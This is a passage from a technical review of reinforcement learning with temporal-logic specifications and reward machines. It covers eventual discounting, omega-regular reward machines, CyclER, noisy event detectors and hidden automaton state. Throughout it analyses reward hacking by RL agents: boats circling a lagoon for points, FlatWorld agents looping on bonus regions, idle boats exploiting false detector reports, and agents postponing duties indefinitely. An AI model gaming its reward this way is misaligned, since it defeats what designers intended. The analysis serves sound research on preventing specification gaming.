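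The frontier alone does not remove the preference for short loops. Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that if some policy satisfies the formula, their algorithm finds one in the limit, but they count any policy with a chance of success above zero as satisfying it, including the risky patrol. They also claim in a further theorem that the policy with the highest reward has the highest chance of success, provided the discount factor is "properly tuned". Their proof requires the expected reward to be proportional to the chance of success, with the same factor for every policy. With a discount per step, the factor is 4.54 for the safe patrol and 9.55 for the risky one, so the proof fails. Hasanbeig and colleagues also suggest discounting only when the agent earns a reward, which would fix this example, but they do not pursue it.

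### Evidence from training

Hahn and colleagues tested the random exit on 21 small problems, the largest of which had 122 states. The set included both of their counterexamples, and on these the learned policies succeeded with probability 1. Because they knew the transition probabilities for every problem, they could confirm the results with a model checker, a program that computes the exact chance of success. This is good evidence that the conversion works on small problems with a suitable ζ.

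Voloshin and colleagues trained agents in four environments, including a continuous plane with coloured zones and a simplified driving simulator, and report that the learned behaviour looked right in each. They compared agents that also learned from counterfactual experiences, much as the simulated cheetah did, with agents that did not. The counterfactual experiences sped up learning in every environment except the driving simulator. Both versions used eventual discounting, so the comparison does not test it. For the continuous environments, they say that determining the probability that a final policy satisfies its formula is an open problem.

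### What a finite amount of training can establish

Choosing the parameters remains difficult. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023) write in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* that earlier work usually proves only that suitable parameters exist, or gives unnecessarily strict bounds that slow learning. They derive better bounds and add a counter of accepting visits to the product, but in their analysis the choice of parameters still depends on the environment. Shao (2025) again describes existing methods with guarantees as impractical in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, because it is unclear how to set the key parameters and the algorithms need too much data.

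A deeper obstacle is that a formula about infinite behaviour can depend on events too rare to appear in training. Suppose that one patrol is safe and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the robot on each round. The safe patrol satisfies "complete rounds infinitely often" with probability 1, while the other satisfies it with probability 0 because the robot is certain to be destroyed eventually. Yet a robot on the risky patrol has a 90 percent chance of completing 1,000 rounds without damage, in which case its record is identical to that of the safe patrol. Longer training would expose this risk, but for any fixed length of training, some risks are too small to detect.

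Voloshin and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Yang, Littman and Carbin, who showed in 2021 that the task of satisfying LTL formulas is not "probably approximately correct" learnable. No algorithm can guarantee that it will probably find a nearly optimal policy within a number of steps fixed without knowledge of the transition probabilities. This result rules out a guarantee that covers all environments at once, so it is consistent with the theorems about ζ and γ, which establish that suitable values exist for each finite environment.

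When γ = 0.99, eventual discounting gives the patrol with the tiny risk a value of about 99 out of 100. The agent therefore chooses this patrol over one that has a 90 percent chance of lasting forever and otherwise fails before its first round. By the formula, this is a serious mistake, because the chosen patrol has no chance of lasting forever. A building owner might well make the same choice, because the patrol averages 10,000 rounds before it fails, which is more than the robot will ever need.

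In such cases, the infinite condition is stricter than the designer needs. Voloshin and colleagues suggest requiring the behaviour for a long but finite time instead. An automaton can count a fixed number of rounds along a chain of nodes without cycles, and the earlier limit on total reward then applies again.

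## Keeping the score and adding a duty to finish

The formulas for endless tasks replace the score. However, a game designer may want targets to keep earning points, and a delivery company may want its robot to save energy, provided the parcel arrives. In these cases, the designer can keep the original score and add a temporal-logic condition as a duty. The agent then has two goals, and whether a reward loop survives depends on how the designer ranks them.

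### Finishing first, points second

In 2023, Hahn and colleagues proposed a combination of this kind, called the omega-regular reward machine, and suggested it as a remedy for the problem in CoastRunners. The boat would still earn discounted points for hitting targets, as long as it eventually finishes the race.

The machine is a Büchi automaton with rewards attached, written ⟨Σ, U, u₀, δ, ρ, F⟩. U is the set of nodes and u₀ is the starting node, as in an ordinary reward machine, and Σ contains the possible sets of events. The transition relation δ gives the permitted next nodes, and the agent picks one if there are several. The function ρ gives each transition a reward, and F is the set of marked transitions.

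The boat's machine needs only two nodes. In the first, every hit on a target earns points and keeps the machine there. Finishing the race moves the machine to the second node, whose self-loop is marked. The machine records whether the race is over, but not which targets the boat has already hit. Its first node therefore has a self-loop with a positive reward, and only the duty to finish prevents the boat from collecting points in the lagoon indefinitely.

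The duty takes priority over the score, which only decides among the policies with the highest possible chance of satisfying the condition. No number of points can make up for even a tiny loss in that chance. In the office with the dangling wire, this priority selects the safe patrol. Hahn and colleagues write that neither a reward machine nor a formula can express such a requirement directly. An ordinary reward machine can imitate it in one environment with a large bonus for finishing, but how large the bonus must be depends on the environment.

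### Training in two phases

Standard learning algorithms maximise a single number, so Hahn and colleagues convert the two goals into one reward. They make two copies of the product, one for scoring and one for the duty, and add a sink state.

1. The agent starts in the scoring copy and receives the ordinary score. At each step it moves to the duty copy with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor of the score.
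2. In the duty copy, hits earn nothing. Marked transitions lead to the sink by the same random exit as before, with parameter ζ, and reaching the sink earns a reward f.

The random switch has the same effect as discounting, because a reward at step k counts only if the agent is still in the scoring copy, which has probability γᵏ⁻¹. The printed definition swaps the probabilities of staying and switching, but the accompanying explanation has them right. For suitable f and ζ, the best total is close to the best score plus f times the highest probability of satisfying the condition.

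The value of f must be large enough to enforce the priority. Suppose that each round of the lagoon earns 3 and sinks the boat with probability p. An extra round gains about 3 and loses f with probability p, so the boat stays out of the lagoon only if f exceeds about 3/p. If the risk is one in a million, f must be above 3 million. The largest f in the paper's experiments is 500. Hahn and colleagues prove that a sufficient value exists for every finite environment, but that value depends on the smallest difference in the chance of success that matters in the environment.

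### Always one more round

A lemma in the same paper shows a weakness in the proposal. An agent chooses between a and b at every step. Choosing a earns 1, choosing b earns nothing, and the duty is to choose b infinitely often. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always chooses a earns 100 but fails the duty. If it switches to b for good after 100 steps, it fulfils the duty and earns 63.4. If it switches after 1,000 steps, it earns 99.996. A longer delay always earns more, so there is no best policy among those that fulfil the duty.

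The boat has to finish only once, and *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* covers that case. In it, Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021) study an agent that must reach a target with the highest possible probability and, subject to that, minimise its discounted costs. In their example, waiting is free and moving to the target costs 1. An agent that moves with probability δ at each step reaches the target with certainty, at an expected cost of

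δ / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

The expected discounted penalty approaches zero as δ, the chance of moving at each step, approaches zero. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 1/10,000, the penalty is only about 0.01, but the agent waits 10,000 steps on average. Penalizing the wait does not necessarily prevent it. With a penalty of 0.1 for each step of waiting, the agent still does better by delaying for any γ below 0.9.

Savas and colleagues also give an exact test for whether a best policy exists. The test removes every action that lowers the chance of reaching the target, then finds the lowest discounted cost achievable with the remaining actions, ignoring the duty. A best policy exists only if some policy with that cost also reaches the target with the highest possible probability. The test works for scores too, because subtracting each step's reward from the largest possible reward turns a score into a cost.

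Neither paper works out the consequence for the boat, so what follows is an inference. In the earlier example, a round of the lagoon lasts ten steps and earns 3, the course takes 100 steps and earns nothing, and γ is 0.99. If circling carries no risk, the highest score is 28.7, and only a boat that circles forever earns it. That boat never finishes, so there is no best policy among those that satisfy the duty. A boat that circles 46 times and then drives the course satisfies the duty with certainty and earns more than 99 percent of 28.7. A boat that circles 138 times first comes within one part in a million of it. The duty to finish does not stop the boat from circling first, and a designer who asks for a score closer to 28.7 gets more rounds.

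The training method leads to the same behaviour. In the scoring copy, the boat learns to circle, and in the duty copy it learns to finish. If it kept using the random switch after training, it would circle for 100 steps on average and earn only about 13.7, because the switch and the discount would both reduce the value of later rounds. Hahn and colleagues therefore recommend following the scoring policy for a fixed number of steps, long enough that the remaining score is negligible, and then changing to the duty policy. For the boat, this means circling and then finishing. Raising f does not change the number of rounds, because harmless circling does not affect the chance of finishing.

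If circling the lagoon carries even a slight risk of sinking, the strict priority instead requires the boat to set off at once. A risk of one in a million can therefore determine whether the boat circles 46 times or not at all, and training is unlikely to measure a risk that small.

Restricting the agent's memory is another way to remove the loop. Savas and colleagues note that a finite problem has only finitely many policies that depend on the current state alone and never choose at random, so one of them must be the best. If each move has only one possible outcome, a boat following such a policy cannot complete a round and still finish, because returning to the same state would make it repeat the round forever. It may still take long detours. Savas and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a policy can meet a given cost limit is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves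 every case efficiently. In the problem their proof uses, the lowest-cost policy postpones a final cost by passing through every other location exactly once. The restriction also excludes policies that choose at random, which many learning algorithms train. Under such a policy, a boat with a small enough chance of leaving on each round can circle for arbitrarily long.

### Deadlines and points that run out

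Other rules limit the circling more directly. The table applies five of them to the same invented example, assuming the round's reward of 3 comes from three targets worth 1 each. The figures are calculations, not experimental results.

| Rule | What the best policy does | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|
| Original score only | Circles forever | 28.7 |
| Original score, finish eventually | None is best, since another round always adds to the score | Approaches 28.7 |
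| Original score, finish by step 200 | Circles ten times, then finishes on the deadline | 18.2 |
| Each target pays once, finish eventually | Circles once, then finishes at any time | 2.7 |
| No score, finish eventually | Finishes at any time | 0 |

A deadline guarantees that a best policy exists, but the boat spends all its spare time circling in the lagoon. Cutting the deadline to 100 steps eliminates the circling, but the designer has to know how long the course takes. If delays on the course are random and every spare step improves the chance of arriving on time, the boat leaves immediately even under a generous deadline, because the duty to finish takes priority over the score.

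Rewarding each target only once removes the reward for a second round but adds none for finishing, so the designer still needs a duty or a bonus to make the boat finish. Any positive bonus is then enough, because it is the only reward left after one round, and discounting makes it worth more the earlier the boat finishes. With the original score, the bonus had to exceed 77.5.

A duty to finish without any score also removes the incentive to circle for reward, but an agent that circles for a thousand steps before finishing satisfies the duty as well as one that goes straight to the finish line. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) addresses this by assigning a higher value to runs that satisfy a formula sooner and to runs that delay an unavoidable failure. However, as with the two patrols, this preference for promptness can favour a short, risky route over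 a long, safe one.

Some duties recur, such as returning to a dock infinitely often. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) combines such duties with the average score per step. In its example, an agent earns 1 per step by staying in one state but must visit another state infinitely often. A best policy exists, but it needs unlimited memory. The agent collects for k steps, makes its visit, and returns to collect again, with k growing without limit. Its average approaches 1, which no policy with finite memory can reach while still making the visits. With a fixed k the average is k/(k + 2), so collecting for 198 steps between visits brings it within 1 percent of the best average.

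Their training method lets the designer control this interval. An extra bit in the machine switches on with probability β at each step. While it is on, every step earns less than the worst ordinary step, until the agent crosses a marked transition. The agent therefore collects rewards for 1/β steps on average before the bit switches on again. The method would not help with a race that ends and brings no further points, because every boat that finishes would average zero points per step in the long run, however many rounds it made first.

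### FlatWorld and its tempting regions

*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) tests what an agent learns when a score competes with a formula, which these calculations do not show. Some of its experiments use FlatWorld, a continuous plane where an agent must visit a red, a green and a yellow region infinitely often and never enter a blue one. The agent also earns a reward each time it visits one of the small purple regions scattered over the plane. These visits contribute nothing to the task, so the purple regions play the same part as the targets in the lagoon.

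The agent maximises R + λV, where R is the discounted score, V is the value of the formula under eventual discounting, and λ is a weight. Shah and colleagues prove that any solution also maximises V if

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ)).

R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards for one step, and ε is a gap in V between the best policies and all others, which the proof assumes is positive. The fraction without ε is the most that any policy can gain in score, so when λ is above the bound, a policy that falls short on V loses more than it can gain in score. In FlatWorld γ is 0.98, and if rewards lie between 0 and 1, λ must exceed 50/ε. Since the gap is usually unknown, Shah and colleagues choose λ by trial.

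Even a large enough λ does not prevent endless delay. In the example with a and b, an agent that chooses b with probability 0.001 at each step has the same V as one that always chooses b, because eventual discounting ignores the time between accepting visits. Lowering the probability further raises the score and leaves V unchanged until the probability reaches zero. The sum R + λV therefore has no maximum, although the gap is positive. Shah and colleagues discuss the lack of a solution only for cases where no policy attains the highest V. The issue matters less in their experiments because FlatWorld training episodes end after 120 steps, which acts as a deadline: an accepting visit after that earns nothing.

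### When a transition can earn credit again

Under eventual discounting, the agent receives no reward for the formula until it has visited all three coloured regions, while purple regions give reward from the start. Shah and colleagues' method, Cycle Experience Replay (CyclER), adds rewards for partial progress through the automaton. It first lists two kinds of route. A minimal accepting path leads from the starting node to an accepting node without going round any smaller cycle. A minimal accepting cycle leads from one accepting node to the next, or back to the same one, under the same restriction.

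Each transition on a route with n transitions earns 1/n. The method records every transition the automaton takes, and repeating a recorded transition earns nothing. The record is cleared only when the automaton enters an accepting node or a new episode starts. The agent can therefore earn at most 1 between two accepting visits, before weighting and discounting.

An example in the paper's appendix shows why the record is necessary. The automaton has an accepting cycle through nodes 3, 1 and 2, where node 3 is accepting, and another cycle through nodes 1, 2 and 0 that never reaches node 3. Both cycles include the transition from 1 to 2, which earns a reward of 1/3 meant to encourage progress. Without the record, an agent could go round the second cycle forever and earn this reward each time, instead of only once.

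The record does not prevent repeated reward from loops that pass through an accepting node. In the many-lap boat race, the 14-step loop without net progress crosses the four-node machine's last transition, as a real lap does. If that transition led to an accepting node, CyclER would clear the record each time and give full credit for the next round.

CyclER chooses the route after the agent has acted. At each accepting visit, or at the end of the episode, it adds up what the preceding steps would have earned on every route and keeps the route with the highest total. In the paper's example, an agent visits red and then green before the episode ends. One route requires all three colours at once and gives 0. Another requires red, then yellow and green together, and gives 1/2. The third takes the colours one at a time and gives 1/3 each for red and green, a total of 2/3, so CyclER uses it. If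 the agent had stopped after red, that step would have earned 1/2 instead of 1/3. The policy receives the environment state, the automaton node and the record, but these don't fully determine a step's reward, which also depends on what the agent does next.

Shah and colleagues prove that maximising this reward still gives nearly the highest chance of satisfying the formula. As with plain eventual discounting, the guarantee requires a limit M on accepting visits in failed runs. To keep the error below 0.01 with M = 100, the discount factor for accepting visits must be at least about 0.9999.

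In two of the three test environments, CyclER also rewards the agent for getting closer to the next transition. This reward equals the change in closeness, so the agent can earn it many times before completing the transition. Moving away earns a negative reward, so the rewards from going back and forth cancel out as long as the same route applies. The appendix, however, describes rewarding positive differences. If an implementation ignored negative ones, the agent could collect reward by repeatedly moving away and back, which is the same problem as with the circling bicycle.

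### Three tests with a competing score

The other two environments use a simulated robot. In ZonesEnv, it must keep visiting four coloured zones, and hazard areas carry a small penalty. In ButtonsEnv, it must keep pressing two buttons while avoiding obstacles that move, and bonus regions give extra reward. Shah and colleagues trained every agent with proximal policy optimization and averaged results over five random seeds. They mainly compared against Voloshin and colleagues' method combining eventual discounting with counterfactual experiences. TLTL and BHNR are older rewards based on how close a run comes to satisfying a formula. The table gives the average number of accepting visits per run, followed by the average score.

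| Method | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 visits, 45.3 | 1.8 visits, −27.8 | 2.6 visits, 30.4 |
| Eventual discounting with the score | 0.0 visits, 103.4 | 0.0 visits, −3.8 | 0.0 visits, 118.8 |
| Eventual discounting without the score | 0.8 visits, 30.8 | 0.0 visits, −2.7 | 0.6 visits, 13.2 |
| TLTL | – | 0.0 visits, −4.0 | 0.0 visits, 9.6 |
| BHNR | – | 0.0 visits, −0.8 | 0.0 visits, 35.8 |

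Agents trained with eventual discounting and the score never completed the task in any of the three environments. In sample runs from FlatWorld, they found a cluster of purple regions and visited it repeatedly, like the boat in the lagoon. Their scores varied widely, averaging 103.4 with a standard deviation of 76.6.

These agents had the automaton's node as an input, since Shah and colleagues define policies over the product. The agents therefore knew how far the task had progressed, but they still looped because the purple regions gave the same reward at every node. The automaton can act as a barrier only if it controls the reward as well as informing the policy.

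The loop was also a poor choice under the reward the agents were trained on, unlike in the lagoon example, where circling can be the best policy. With λ at 1,000, one accepting visit gave far more reward than the purple regions, whose discounted total could not exceed 50 if each step gave at most 1. The agents had apparently not discovered the larger reward. This explains why partial credit helped even though CyclER used a lower λ of 400.

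CyclER's results still depended on the weight λ. In FlatWorld, its agents averaged no accepting visits with λ at 100 or 200, and about two at 300 or 400. The score fell from 69.6 at λ = 200 to 37.2 at λ = 300. It was 34.3 at λ = 400, but the main comparison reports 45.3 for the same setting, so small differences between scores mean little. When Shah and colleagues removed the score from CyclER's training, accepting visits stayed about the same, at 2.2, but the score dropped from 45.3 to 27.4. The agent trained on both goals made detours to purple regions and still completed its rounds.

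A few visits to accepting states are also weak evidence that an agent will keep completing the task. One agent trained without the score completed the FlatWorld task once, then turned back and made no clear progress towards a second round.

### The comparison that is missing

Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning on nine small problems with between 6 and 1,254 product states, and checked that the learned values matched an exact calculation. The problems include the office with the wire but, again, no boat race, and the experiments include no competing method. A 16-state problem called "promises" is the closest to the boat's situation, since the agent receives advances in return for a promise to fulfil an obligation later. The check confirms that the conversion into a single reward works on these problems, but it does not measure how long an agent puts off its duty.

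None of the studies described so far holds the score fixed and compares how often agents loop with and without automaton state. Shah and colleagues vary the reward for the formula and the weight λ, but they do not remove the automaton node from the policy's inputs. Boat Race would suit such a test, with three agents. The first would see only its cell and receive the original arrow reward. The second would receive the same reward but also see the current node of the four-node machine. The third would also see the node but receive the machine's reward instead. In theory, racing and looping should remain tied for the first two agents, and only the third should have a reason to race.

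## When the automaton is told the wrong thing or its state is hidden

The third agent in that test has an incentive to race only if the event reports are accurate and the machine describes the task correctly. To learn the task reliably, it also has to see the machine's current node or infer it. In practice, detectors make mistakes, people and programs produce faulty machines, and some agents never see the node.

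### A camera that misreads the buoys

Suppose a boat race has four numbered checkpoints, 25 steps apart, and a machine gives a reward of 3 for each one the boat passes in order. A camera reads the number on the nearest buoy and always detects a checkpoint when the boat passes it. But while the boat idles beside a buoy, each reading has a probability p of wrongly giving the next number in the machine's sequence. Assume the readings are independent and a racing boat passes too quickly to cause false readings.

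An idle boat gets a false report every 1/p steps on average, which is every 20 steps when p = 0.05. A racing boat needs 25 steps to reach the next checkpoint. The one-lap machine ends at the fourth checkpoint, and the many-lap machine returns to its first node. The table gives the average reward from the machine over 1,000 steps.

| Behaviour | One-lap machine | Many-lap machine |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 12 | 120 |
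| Idling, p = 0.05 | about 12 | 150 |
| Idling, p = 0.01 | about 12 | 30 |

The machine without cycles still limits the total reward to 12, as proved earlier, but the idle boat collects all 12 without moving. The many-lap machine has no such limit, so the idle boat's reward keeps growing. Idling beats racing whenever p exceeds 1/25, so the accuracy the designer needs depends on the distance between checkpoints.

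A step penalty does not help when p = 0.05. In the many-lap race, it reduces both boats' returns equally. In the one-lap race, it favours idling, because the idle boat finishes after 80 steps on average and the racing boat after 100.

The designer could require two matching reports in a row, using an extra node for each checkpoint. With p = 0.05, this raises the average wait for a false advance from 20 steps to 420, but only if the errors are independent. If glare at one spot always makes buoy 1 look like buoy 2, the second report will be wrong too. The fixed order of the checkpoints still limits the damage, because this error can replace only checkpoint 2. The boat must still pass the other three or find spots that are mistaken for them.

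### Agents that mistake waiting for progress

Li, Chen and colleagues examined correlated errors of this kind in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024). In one of their tasks, a robot has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite, so it keeps a probability for each node of the reward machine. One of their update rules treats every dig as new evidence. If the robot gives a cell a 0.3 chance of holding gold, the rule raises its belief that it has gold to 0.51 after two digs there, and to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs. The true chance stays at 0.3, because the cell yields gold every time or never. Robots trained with this rule dug repeatedly in the same places.

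In another task, a robot has to finish three kitchen chores and leave the house. Each chore has a one-third chance of being done already, but the robot cannot check this from outside the kitchen. Under the same rule, its belief that a given chore is done reaches 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps, or about 98 percent after ten. The trained robot often wandered outside the kitchen and never went in.

These robots did not collect false reward, because Li and colleagues computed the training reward from the true events. They prove that the choice of detector leaves the best policy unchanged, so the kitchen robot's behaviour was a failure to learn, not an exploit. Their best method trains a network to estimate the automaton's current node from the whole history. It performed nearly as well as an agent that could see the true events in all four test environments, but in the three larger ones the network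 first needed 2,000 episodes labelled with the true nodes.

### Learning a machine from unreliable events

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, drop the assumption that a designer supplies the machine. Their method, Prob-IRM, learns it from noisy event records while the agent trains:

1. The agent acts on the environment state and its current probabilities for the machine's nodes.
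2. After each episode, the program compares these probabilities with how the episode really ended.
3. If the average mismatch grows too large, the program draws ten definite event sequences from each noisy record.
4. A logic-based learning system searches for a machine that explains most of the heavily weighted sequences without being too complicated. If the program accepts a new machine, the policy starts training afresh.

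The method needs one reliable signal, because it assumes that the agent always knows whether an episode has ended and whether it succeeded.

Parac and colleagues tested six tasks, three on an office grid and three in a continuous world of moving coloured balls. They set the probability that a detector's report was correct to 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. In the main tests, only the detectors for the first required events were noisy. Prob-IRM performed about as well as agents with a handcrafted machine in most conditions, though it took longer to learn. On the hardest office task, visiting four places in order, it did worse at 0.8, and they attribute this to one difficult set of maps. An older method that treats every report as true did well on five of the six tasks without noise but got worse when noise was added.

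At 0.8, performance was high on tasks with sequences of up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. Each added place makes an error-free record of a successful episode less likely, so the learning system has fewer good examples.

A detector that seems accurate can still give unreliable reports when the event is rare. In one example from Parac and colleagues, a coffee detector is right 99 percent of the time whether or not coffee is present, but only 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee machine. A report of coffee is therefore correct only 65 percent of the time. If the agent pushes against a wall and gets the same report twice more, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and say it had little practical effect in their experiments.

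In Prob-IRM, unlike in the gold and kitchen tasks, mistaken beliefs affect the training reward. Before shaping, the reward for a step is the increase in the probability that the machine has reached its success node, minus the increase in the probability that it has reached its failure node. These differences telescope over an episode, so waiting can never bring the total above 1. This limit is like the one on acyclic machines, but it holds even though the agent is unsure which node the machine is in.

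False progress can still end an episode too early, because the program stops once the two final nodes have a combined probability of at least 0.5. When Parac and colleagues made all three detectors noisy in a coffee-delivery task, small errors accumulated in this way with the handcrafted machine. Errors accumulated more slowly with the learned machine, which performed better. Parac and colleagues also cite earlier work in which false reports led agents to skip necessary subtasks. Anyone able to tamper with a detector could presumably cause such errors deliberately.

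### Machines with wrong transitions

An automaton can be wrong even when every event is reported correctly. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the agent can reach only by passing the coffee machine. Their method would learn an automaton that requires only reaching the office, because this simpler rule fits every successful record. The mistake is harmless until the agent can reach the office by a route that avoids the coffee machine.

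The same preference for small machines could bring back the loop in Boat Race. Suppose a program sees only boats that race, each earning 3 at every arrow, and looks for the smallest machine that explains these rewards. A single node that gives 3 for any arrow fits, but it is the original faulty reward. To rule it out, the program needs at least one record of a boat entering the same arrow twice in a row and earning nothing the second time, which expert demonstrations are unlikely to include. In *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022) learn an automaton from optimal demonstrations and then assume that it captures everything the policy needs to know about the past.

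Prob-IRM's learned machines, however wrong, cannot contain a cycle that gives repeated positive reward, because only the success node gives a positive reward and no transition leads out of it. A faulty machine may still accept too early or never accept. Parac and colleagues judge the machines mainly by the returns of the trained agents, so their results don't show how often the machines are wrong. An agent may also get high returns with a faulty machine, such as one that leaves out a step the environment forces the agent to take anyway.

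*ARM-FM* (2025) and *RM-VLM* (2026) also generate machines with large pretrained models, and *RM-VLM* starts from a task description in ordinary language. The effect of an error in the machine depends on the kind of error. For example, suppose a model writes the one-lap machine for Boat Race but adds a plausible rule that any backward move returns the boat to the first node. Stepping back off arrow 1 then makes that arrow's reward available again, which restores the original two-cell loop.

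A missing transition is less dangerous. If the machine stays where it is and gives no reward, the omission cannot create a rewarding cycle, though it may make the task impossible to finish. Leaving out a penalty can create such a cycle, as in the parcel example. The test for rewarding cycles would detect the added reset and the missing penalty before training starts, but not a missing step in a machine without cycles.

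### Agents that have to work out the state themselves

An agent that cannot see the automaton's state may still infer it from past events. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested whether an agent learns to do this from reward alone. Each task is a hidden automaton that updates its state whenever it receives a symbol. At every step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees all the symbols and the time remaining but never the automaton's state. It earns a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 if not. In the parity task, for example, the agent succeeds if the sequence contains an even number of 1s.

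Allchin divided the agent's success rate by the best possible rate, which he could compute exactly because he knew the automaton. He also measured whether a simple classifier could read the true state from the network's internal activity, and he trained the same kind of network directly on the correct states to confirm that it could track them.

With A2C, the algorithm that also produced loops in Boat Race, the parity agent scored 0.66, about the same as random play at 0.67, and the classifier found no trace of the state. PPO, a stronger algorithm, raised the score to about 0.8 and recovered part of the state. Its scores fell as tasks required more counting. The agent scored 0.94 when it had to track the remainder of a binary number divided by 3, but only 0.46 when the divisor was 11.

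The main test used 153 randomly generated automata with three to seven states. In 103 of them, which Allchin calls permutation automata, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. If two histories lead to different states, adding the same symbols to both never brings them to the same state, so a policy cannot recover the state from recent symbols alone. PPO agents failed to learn the state in 86 of these 103 automata and in 20 of the other 50. He counted a failure when the classifier achieved, on average, less than half of the possible improvement over guessing the most common state.

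Agents that failed to learn the state rarely found a shortcut that worked nearly as well. Only 2 of the 106 failures reached 85 percent of the best possible success rate, and the median was 48 percent. Each episode had a single reward at the end, so agents could not collect it repeatedly. The experiment therefore shows how hard a hidden state is to learn, but it does not show how often hiding the state leads to repeated collection.

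The four-node machine for Boat Race is not a permutation automaton, because entering arrow 2 takes it to the same node from either u₁ or u₂. It therefore belongs to the group that failed less often, though still in 40 percent of cases. The boat's own moves also cause its events, whereas half of each sequence in Allchin's tasks consisted of random symbols.

Small hints about the state helped considerably. In the task with a divisor of 5, agents without hints scored 0.50 in one set of runs and 0.72 in another. The score rose to 0.90 when an extra signal revealed the state at 10 percent of steps and was random otherwise. A designer who has the machine can pass its current node to the policy at every step, so the policy does not need to infer it. However, in a task that required the sequence to end in 1000, the agent achieved only 41 percent of the best possible success rate, even though the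 classifier could recover much of the state from the network's activity.
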